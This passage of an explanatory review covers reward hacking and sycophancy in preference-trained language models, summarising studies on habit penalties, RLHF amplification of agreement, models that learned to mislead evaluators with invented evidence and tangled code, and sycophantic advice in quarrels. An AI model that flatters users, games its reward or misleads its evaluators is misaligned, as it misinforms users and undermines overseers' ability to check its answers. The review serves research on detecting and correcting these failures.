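Here r_RM is the reward model's score, and h_j is 1 if the answer shows habit j and 0 if it doesn't. The sum runs over the penalties active at that step. The weight λ was 0.5, so each penalised habit lowers the reward by 0.5. Suppose one reply scores 1.4 but opens with filler, asks three questions at once and lectures the person about sleep. If all three habits have active penalties, its reward is 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1. A plainer reply that scores 0.9 and triggers no penalty keeps its 0.9, so training now favours the plainer one.

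The counselling run produced 20 penalties. They covered habits such as telling people they had reached an insight before they had said so, and offering a menu of two options. The story run produced 15, including one for villains who change their minds after a short speech and one for stakes that escalate to a cosmic scale. Training with the penalties gave higher benchmark scores and lower reward-model scores:

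| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Average reward-model score, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The scores still slipped a little after their peak, but by much less. The method can only respond to habits that have already appeared, so replies opening with "Okay" spread just as fast in the run with penalties until a penalty covering them took effect. The most common habits never disappeared completely, and checking every answer adds to the cost of training.

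It is harder to say how much the answers improved. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks. The two other judges found a similar or larger advantage for the penalties in counselling, so it is unlikely that the advantage there came only from GLM 5.2 favouring its own rules. But the instructions given to GLM 5.2 named length, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical faults, and MindEval marks counsellors down for formulaic replies. Some of the gain may therefore reflect stylistic preferences common to language models.

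The penalties can also override the psychologists' preferences. One of them lowers the counsellor's score for offering an observation and asking to be corrected if it is wrong. A psychologist might value that caution, and the reward model may have scored it highly for that reason. Ratings of the trained counsellors by psychologists or patients would help to settle the question, but Baldo and colleagues report none. Each result also comes from a single run.

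### Why retraining the reward model did not end the hacking

The penalties showed Baldo and colleagues what their counselling reward model got wrong, so they tried to correct those errors with new training data. From the answers written during training, they picked ones that triggered no penalty and that the original reward model scored in its top quarter. They paired each with an answer to the same prompt that triggered at least one penalty, and marked the penalty-free answer as preferred. They added these roughly 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

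When they trained a policy on the new reward model alone, its MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The new pairs covered only habits that the earlier policy had already found, and a new round of training could lead to others. The earlier counsellor had padded its replies, but some high-scoring replies now ended a conversation with a single word, such as "Night." Baldo and colleagues describe the new habits as mostly different from the old ones, although both lists include stacking questions and restating what the person had just said.

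The repair may also have been limited because they chose new pairs whose preferred answers all had high scores from the old reward model. Any flaw that no penalty had yet described could pass into the new one. Ordinary testing showed no sign of trouble with either reward model. The old one predicted 78.48% of the choices in the test set correctly, and the new one 78.61%. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with similar test results hold up about equally well under optimisation, which fits what happened here.

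### How a habit spreads without a decision to cheat

A policy can end up hacking its reward even if every part of this process works as intended. The psychologists chose the replies they thought were better, and the reward model learned to predict their choices. The policy then wrote replies by sampling words, so a few happened to open with "Okay". If those replies scored slightly above their group's average, training made the opening slightly more likely in the next batch. If each step raised the odds of the opening by 5%, its share would grow from 1% of replies to 57% in 100 steps.

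None of this requires the policy to know what psychologists want, or that the reward model differs from them. A creator who types "seggs" believes a filter would catch "sex" and wants to get past it, but the update that makes "Okay" more common uses only the reply, its score and the average score of its group.

The reward model scores one reply at a time, so it can't detect the repetition. A single reply that opens with "Okay" or a single story about a galactic empire is fine, and the fault appears only when someone reads many answers together. Baldo and colleagues tried to make repetition visible by having the counsellor write up to four replies in the same conversation and including its earlier replies in the reward model's input, but the MindEval score still rose and then fell.

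The story writer writes out its reasoning before each story, and the share of these passages that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. This might suggest that the model had learned something about its raters. The reward model scored only the stories, so it never rewarded the forum's name directly, but mentioning the forum may have helped the model write in a style that Reddit readers like. Baldo and colleagues treat the mentions as another repeated pattern that had spread into the reasoning, and they report no passage in which the model weighed what would score well against what would make a good story.

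Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

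## Assistants that agree with mistaken users

The counselling and story models picked up habits because their reward models overvalued certain answers. A reward model that predicts raters correctly can also teach bad habits if raters sometimes prefer the worse answer. The best-studied case is sycophancy, where an assistant agrees with a user's false statement and people comparing answers may rate the reply highly. Such replies can leave users more sure of their mistakes. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update and soon withdrew it because it flattered people too much.

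### Five assistants in 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants trained with human feedback: Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

In one task, the assistants commented on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems. Their comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the text and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. Claude 2 called the reasoning in an argument about why the sun looks white from space "logically sound" when the user liked the argument, but wrote that the same argument rested on "a flawed premise" when the user disliked it.

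In another task, the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer 32% of the time and Claude 1.3 86% of the time. More of these changes went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On 98% of questions, Claude 1.3 also admitted to mistakes it hadn't made. When the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, even tentatively, accuracy fell by up to 27%, and Llama 2's fell most.

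The last task used 15 famous poems. The user asked for an analysis of each one but named the wrong poet, and the assistants often repeated the error, for example by discussing John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath. The researchers had checked that each assistant could name the right poet when asked directly, so the assistants didn't repeat the error because they didn't know who wrote the poem.

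### What raters choose

Sharma and colleagues then looked for the cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, better written or closer to the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model used these comparisons to predict the crowdworkers' choices and was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

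Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points with everything else equal. Raters also favoured truthful answers, and the two preferences conflict only when the user is wrong.

To study that conflict, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions. They compared persuasive, sycophantic answers that endorsed the misconception with two kinds of correction, one that just said the user was wrong and one that also explained why. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. That figure partly reflects a preference for detailed, well-written answers, because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The explained corrections, which are a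 fairer comparison, usually scored higher than the sycophantic answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

Crowdworkers also compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections. They had no internet access and hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves. They tended to choose the correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

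In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured the raters' preference on a larger scale. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. They had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, using three datasets: the Anthropic dataset; Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions; and Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries.

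| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Chosen answer less agreeable | Margin, all claims | Margin, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Leaving out ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. The Chatbot Arena result in the last column is more worrying, because users clearly favoured agreement even when their moral or interpersonal claims were invalid. Raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable answer to such claims. Raters' preference for agreement therefore depends on who they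 are, what they are judging and what the developer asks them to do.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how a mild preference among raters can become a stronger habit in a model. They start with the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would reach if it worked perfectly:

π_β(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · e^(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x).

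An answer's new probability is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score and divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the average of that factor over the starting model's answers, so dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Here β is the inverse of the penalty weight it stood for earlier, so a larger β now means more optimisation pressure. At β = 2, if one answer scores one point more than another, its probability relative to the other's is multiplied by e², or about 7.4.

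Now let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. The change in the agreement rate is

Cov(A, e^(β · r)) / Z(x),

where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to get the larger factors. The same quantity can be written as

p · (1 − p) · (m_agree − m_correct) / Z(x).

Here p is the starting model's agreement rate, and m_agree and m_correct are the average factors for agreeing and correcting answers. Agreement increases if m_agree is larger than m_correct. The size of the increase also depends on p, because this kind of training can only reweight answers that the starting model already gives.

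When optimisation pressure is weak, whether the agreement rate rises or falls depends only on whether agreeing answers or corrections have the higher average score. Under strong pressure, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 1. Nine in ten corrections score 0, and one in ten is excellent and scores 3, so corrections average only 0.3. Under weak pressure (β = 0.5), the agreement rate rises to 55%. Under stronger pressure (β = 2), it falls to 15% because the excellent corrections carry much more weight.

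The reward gap comes from raters' choices between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly and the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly, the mean reward gap is the average of log(P / (1 − P)) over all such pairs, where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time in every pair, the gap is log(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.5.

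Raters can choose agreement in most comparisons even when correction gets the higher average reward. Suppose nine tenths of the agreeing answers win 60% of the time, but the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are about −0.09, so correction gets the higher average reward. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters badly, for instance because their preferences are cyclic, a bias towards agreement guarantees agreement a higher average reward only if the bias is large compared with the formula's errors.

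Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. An agreeing answer can feel more supportive, and a rater who shares the user's misconception may think the answer is right. They conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts. The high Chatbot Arena figure is consistent with this, but the three datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test it.

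### A worked example

Suppose raters choose agreement 62% of the time, so every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5β). If the starting model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time, its initial odds of agreeing are 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43.

At β = 2, the odds become 0.43 × 2.72 = 1.17, which is an agreement rate of 54%. At β = 4, they become 0.43 × 7.39 = 3.17, or 76%, which is higher than the 62% of the time that raters chose agreement. The rate would approach 100% if β kept growing, because training favors the higher-scoring answer rather than matching the raters' rate. If raters preferred agreement 59% of the time, close to the overall figure in the Anthropic data, the rate at β = 4 would be 65%.

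A starting model that agrees with mistaken users only 1% of the time is much safer. At β = 2 its rate rises to only 2.7%, because the same multiplication applies to much smaller odds. The calculation uses only starting probabilities and scores, so the result is the same whether or not the model has information that the user is wrong.

Best-of-n selection works in a similar way. The change in the agreement rate is

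n · Cov(A, U^(n−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. In the example, an agreeing answer wins whenever the sample contains at least one. With four answers, the chance of that is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Selection uses only the order of the scores, so a gap of 0.01 between every agreeing answer and every correction would give the same result. In practice the scores overlap, which makes the effect smaller.

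### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions from the 2023 sycophancy study, using versions in which a user suggests an answer or challenges the assistant's. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to correct any error. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

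On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an answer. Style may explain some of this, because instructions to support the user could also change an answer's tone or length, and the researchers didn't control for either.

They then divided the prompts by the sign of the reward gap and applied best-of-n selection to ordinary answers from another model. As n increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. Some match was likely because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers. The test is still useful because a gap measured on one model's scripted answers predicted the effect on a different model's ordinary answers. This second model was also more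 sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

The reward favoured correction on the other 60 to 70% of prompts, so an average over all prompts can hide a rise in agreement on the rest. Suppose the starting model agrees 30% of the time on every prompt, and the reward is 0.5 higher for agreement on 35% of prompts and 0.5 higher for correction on the others. At β = 2, agreement rises to 54% on the prompts where the reward favours it, but the overall rate falls to 28%. At β = 4, agreement is 76% on those prompts and 5% on the others, and the overall rate is back at 30%.

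This may be one reason Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects. Best-of-n selection with Claude 2's reward model made answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a wrong poet's name. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 repeated wrong poets' names more often, and its feedback became more biased toward the user's opinion. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accordingly takes the theory to show that whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy depends on bias in the comparison data.

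### Sycophancy before preference training

The theory describes what preference training adds to a starting model, which may already be sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three families of small open models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. Its three benchmarks test whether a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, shares the user's opinions, and validates people who ask for personal advice.

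Each model's sycophancy score after supervised training was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. One of the largest increases came after preference training, when OLMo 3's rate of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage that didn't use raters' preferences.

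These results count against the idea that raters are the main source of sycophancy, at least in these models. They fit the theory reasonably well, because it predicts a large increase only where the reward favours agreement and the model still has room to agree more. Yang and colleagues caution that much of the supervised training data was written by larger models that had already had preference training, so some raters' preferences may have entered that way. All three families also learned directly from preference pairs, without the separate reward model that the other experiments used.

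The word "sycophancy" also covers behaviours with different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. Even models trained only to predict text moved toward an answer suggested by someone in the prompt, and they moved more for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. But these models mostly kept their own answers when the user objected with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right."

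Where the researchers could compare a further-trained version with its pretrained model, the further-trained version always gave way to that objection more often. In the two families with intermediate versions, the models already did this after supervised training. Preference training then reduced the tendency in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

Yao and colleagues also found that the protection in the 1% example was limited. When the user objected by naming another answer, the released versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo 2 changed nearly all of their answers, even the ones they were most confident in. A model can therefore be confident in its first answer and still be likely to agree with a mistaken user in the next turn.

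Preference training can produce sycophancy even when the data doesn't reward it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training on neutral preference pairs can make a model give in to users more often, depending on which model wrote the answers. If so, removing raters' preference for agreement would still leave at least one other cause of sycophancy.

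### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that stops preference training from increasing sycophancy. On prompts with a false claim, they subtract a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement at its starting rate is

λ = (1/β) · log(m_agree / m_correct),

or zero if that number is negative. In the worked example, agreeing answers score exactly 0.5 more than corrections, so m_agree / m_correct is e^(0.5β) and λ is 0.5 whatever the value of β. With the penalty, agreeing and correcting answers score the same and the agreement rate stays at 30%.

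They prove that this policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the starting model. The other effects of preference training therefore change as little as possible. But the penalty only prevents an increase, so if supervised training had already brought agreement to 80%, it would stay at 80%.

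The penalty has the same form as those Baldo and colleagues subtract for bad habits, and it also needs a detector. The detector must identify both that the user's claim is false and that the answer endorses it. If it flags a true claim as false, training penalises the model for correctly agreeing. Endorsement can also be hard to detect, since an answer can accept a false premise without saying so or leave out the fact that contradicts it.

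Missed cases are especially harmful because training favours them. Suppose the 30% of answers that agree with the user are made up of 24% that agree openly and 6% that agree in a veiled way the detector misses. Open agreement loses its advantage of 0.5, but veiled agreement keeps it. At β = 4, open agreement falls to 17% of answers while veiled agreement rises to 32%. Detected agreement would therefore fall from 24% to 17%, even though total agreement had risen from 30% to 49%.

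One current grader, built by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, checks for omissions and implicit endorsement as well as open agreement, and it matched human reviewers' judgements on about 92% of examples. Those reviewers judged ordinary answers, though, and the match could be worse on answers from a model trained to avoid the grader's penalty.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n selection. No one has yet shown that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder penalty would.

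### A hack or a wrong target

In the worked example, the raters choose agreement 62% of the time, and the reward model predicts this rate correctly. The problem is using their choices as the target, so collecting more comparisons from the same people would only confirm the gap of 0.5.

On one view, sycophancy isn't reward hacking when raters themselves prefer it. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a feature of the preferences, not a failure to model them. If a developer sets out to produce the answers that raters prefer, the tuned model does what the developer wanted, and the developer chose a bad goal. The same applies to a company that rewards hours of conversation and gets them.

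On the other view, developers' goal is accurate and useful answers, and they collect raters' choices as a stand-in for it. Even a reward model that matches those choices perfectly is therefore a proxy, and if its score rises while answers become less accurate, that is reward hacking in the informal sense. Sharma and colleagues take this view when they write that assistants "exploit" the weaknesses of human feedback.

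Agreeing with a mistaken user is easier to call a hack when the question is factual. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer and didn't tell them to favour agreement, whereas raters in Ouyang and colleagues' project put helpfulness first because their instructions said so. Raters who fall for a persuasive falsehood would probably choose differently if they could check the facts, so their choice is a poor measure of what they or the developer want. When someone describes a quarrel and asks who was right, a preference for a supportive answer is harder to call an error. The developer has to decide whether the assistant should provide support or judgement.

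The stricter definition by Laidlaw and colleagues requires that the reward correlate with the true objective under the starting model and that the tuned model then do worse than the starting model. In the example with 35% and 65% of prompts, the tuned model at β = 2 is slightly less sycophantic overall, so the whole set doesn't count as hacking. The 35% alone doesn't count either, because the reward favoured the wrong answers there from the beginning. Yet tuning raises the rate of false answers on those prompts from 30% to 54%.

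The experiments with public reward models can't show whether a particular reward gap comes from raters or from the reward model's errors, which matters in practice. *One Bias After Another* (2026) gives some evidence that reward models add errors of their own. It measured how often five public reward models, after judging a question correctly, switched to a wrong answer when the user suggested it. On a standard set of exam questions, the rate ranged from 22% to 55%. Within one model family, the model with 0.6 billion parameters switched 35% of the time, and the one with 8 billion switched 22% of the time. If both learned from the same comparisons, raters can't account for that difference.

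A better reward model can fix errors of that kind, but it would reproduce a real preference for agreement more faithfully. To correct for that preference, a developer has to change whom it asks, what it asks them or how much weight it gives to different kinds of claim. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from written rules or other models, but those sources can reintroduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked out values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a language model reward agreement, and had it turn them into rubrics. A small model trained on these rubrics showed about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than models trained on versions that played the values down.

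## Answers that convince or please the person judging them

People who judge answers may not be able to tell that an answer is wrong, or they may like an answer that is bad for them. A 2024 experiment measured how often trained models fooled paid evaluators, and a study in *Science* in March 2026 measured how people rate advice that takes their side in a quarrel.

### Evaluators who accept wrong answers

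In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate, using two tasks with answers they could check.

In the reading task, a model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Three to five people with no time limit had already decided on the correct answer. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests, 34 on average. Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

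The team trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of answers to this kind of question and once with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. The programming model earned a reward if its program passed the two easiest unit tests. The team meant this rule to imitate evaluators in a pilot study, who had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The rule's correlation with the evaluators was 0.59, almost as high as the evaluators' correlation with each other, which was 0.63.

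People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. They could consult the passage, but its roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) would take most people about 15 minutes to read. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

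| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more often than they would have been by chance.

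Approval rose in all three runs, but accuracy barely improved. In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that accuracy in the Chatbot Arena run was about 52% before training and 50% after, which is no better than guessing between two answers.

Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the run, made more mistakes on the trained model's answers, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions in the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs in the programming task, so laziness doesn't explain it either.

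### How the answers misled people

The reading model often invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented quotations and statistics more believable. It also picked out real phrases from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could fool even an evaluator who checked them.

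The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions. Evaluators found it hard to follow, so they relied on running a few tests. In one case, a program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem was clearly laid out and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it often failed the first test an evaluator tried. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

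Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true reward, given only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. Accuracy improved, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong answers than they did after training with the flawed rewards. The effect therefore depended at least partly on the flaws in the reward, not on reinforcement learning alone.

### Whether the researchers caused the behaviour

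Wen and colleagues call the behaviour unintended and describe their training methods as standard. Unlike some earlier experimenters, they didn't tell the models to deceive anyone or train them on deceptive examples.

Chandna and colleagues examined the code and concluded that major bugs may have produced much of the result. During reinforcement learning, neither reward model for the reading task received the passage, so neither could check an argument against it. The policy received only the beginning of the passage. Using GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones, they estimated that about 86 to 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer. When they reran the original setup, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

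Such a policy usually has no way to determine the right answer, so it can't be hiding it. It guesses, and training rewards it for defending the guess well. Wen and colleagues told the critics that the missing information was part of the design, since real evaluators also lack the time to check everything. But their paper doesn't mention that information was missing, so readers would reasonably have assumed that the model had the whole passage.

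The critics then repeated the Chatbot Arena run with a newer model, Llama 3.1. They gave the policy and the reward model the full passage and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the policy learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passage therefore seems to account for most of the gain in accuracy, while the newer model or the new instructions may have been enough to stop the reward hacking.

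Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three runs and used no human evaluators. Their corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers were. They also found that the setup for the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. These faults are less serious, so the programming result is stronger evidence than the reading result, though it rests on only ten evaluators.

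The critics accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has happened in real products trained on users' feedback. They dispute whether this experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary training. The reading results support the narrower claim that, when neither the policy nor the reward model has the information needed to find the right answer, training can produce wrong answers that people find more convincing.

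### People who prefer to hear that they were right

Someone asking for advice about a quarrel usually knows more about it than any outside evaluator, but may still reward a bad answer. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often assistants endorse what users say they did or plan to do. According to their 2025 preprint of the same title, they tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and open models from Meta and DeepSeek. Newer models may behave differently.

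On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the person's actions 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The researchers also chose 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had blamed the poster. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. On 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a former supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

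The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which would make it 49 percentage points. It can't be a relative increase for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero.

For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the rates also exclude replies that took no explicit side. For the advice requests, this left a median of only 885 replies per model. The rates therefore show how often a model endorsed the user when it explicitly took a side, and a typical reply may have been more neutral.

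### What one conversation changed

The team then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the person in one of four Reddit disputes. They read a reply that either approved of that person's behaviour or blamed them, as the Reddit community had. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants were told it came from a person or an AI.

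In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified for one group and as unjustified for the other. The table gives the estimated difference between people who got approval and people who got criticism, on seven-point scales:

| Experiment | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the conflict | Rated quality of the reply | Would use or ask again |
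|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

"Willing to repair" combines three questions about apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The effects on people's judgement of themselves were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three experiments. Even there, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on willingness to repair ran from −0.75 to −0.22, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

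Participants also trusted the approving model more, by 6 to 9% in the first and third experiments. Each person received only one kind of reply, so "preferred" here means that the group that received approving replies gave higher ratings.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of approval from the effect of criticism, because Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group. They left one out partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The chatbot that called people's behaviour unjustified may have caused some of the difference by making them more willing to apologise.

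In the live chat, no one had established who was at fault in the participants' own conflicts. Some participants may have been right, in which case their greater confidence would be justified. The first two experiments are better evidence of a harmful preference, because the Reddit community had blamed the person in each dispute. But its verdicts reflect one online community's norms, and the experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they repaired a real relationship.

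### Why more raters are not enough

An evaluator who accepts a faulty program will usually reject it after seeing it fail a test. Someone who likes advice that takes their side in a quarrel may already know all the relevant facts, so more information may not change their rating. Adding raters also affects the two cases differently.

Having several people vote on each answer helps when most of them would notice the fault, but makes matters worse when most would miss it. In the reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the assistant was trained with the task-specific reward model and 65.1% afterward. If 11 people voted on each answer, made mistakes independently, and were equally likely to be fooled by every wrong answer, a majority would accept 27% of wrong answers before training and 85% afterward. In practice, some wrong answers fool many more people than others do, and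 voting lets those through.

In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten people tried to tell from text alone whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to do a task or had only appeared to. Their majority vote correctly identified none of the 15 responses that had complied. The study was small and its author had deliberately made the task hard, but it illustrates that extra readers can't supply information missing from the text.

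Cleaner data can remove careless judgements, but Wen and colleagues had already done much of that cleaning. They trained and screened their evaluators, keeping 35 of 45 for the reading task and 10 of 20 for programming, and dropped people who blindly agreed with the model. The remaining evaluators still accepted many more of the model's wrong answers after its training than before.

If people like the wrong thing, a larger sample only measures that preference more precisely. In the live chat, the approving model's advantage in rated quality was 0.46, with a confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.66. If the estimate stayed the same, four times as many participants would narrow the interval to roughly 0.36 to 0.56, but people would still prefer approval, and training can amplify that preference.

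There is also no obvious group of raters to remove. Cheng and colleagues had already excluded people who failed an attention check. They found that age, personality, attitudes to AI and the other traits they tested made no significant difference to how much more highly people rated the approving replies.

### Better-informed, slower and assisted judging

One reply is that these judges worked under poor conditions and better ones would narrow both gaps. The corrected reading experiment supports this for cases where judges lack information. Accuracy improved greatly once the policy and the reward model had the whole passage. However, the grader there was a model, and the experiment didn't test whether people would improve as much.

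Extra time helps only if judges can use it to check the answer. The people who determined the correct answers in the reading task had both the passage and unlimited time. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit but didn't have the full passage. Training on that reward model produced the highest error rate in the experiment, though this may be partly because the reward model itself didn't have the passage.

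Developers can also give judges an AI assistant that points out faults. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) calls the results of such methods "promising but mixed". It cites CriticGPT, a model that criticises other models' answers. CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In such a case, the human judge adds little protection if the critic is wrong. The same paper reports that debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge, helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't.

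AI assistance can also make judges agree without making them more accurate. In a small trial described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have shown everyone the same real faults or steered them all to the same opinion. One participant who went back to the paper worried that the critique could be biased, but the AI found nothing wrong when it checked its own critique.

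There is less evidence that better conditions would help people who like advice that is bad for them. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, participants trusted a reply less when they believed it came from an AI, but approval influenced their judgement just as much. Making the reply less warm didn't reduce this influence either.

Some participants may also have misunderstood what kind of advice they were getting. People often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and in the second experiment approval had a stronger effect on those who saw the adviser as more objective. Participants might have rated the chatbot lower if they had known it would approve of whatever they had done. Cheng and colleagues suggest that making sycophancy visible could change people's preferences, but they didn't test this.

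One way to slow the judging could be to ask people again weeks later, when they know how the quarrel turned out. The researchers recommend that developers train models for long-term social outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction, but their participants rated the advice straight after receiving it. No one has yet tested whether people would still prefer the approving chatbot after losing a friend, or after an apology had worked.

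## Two failures in ChatGPT: flattery and goblins

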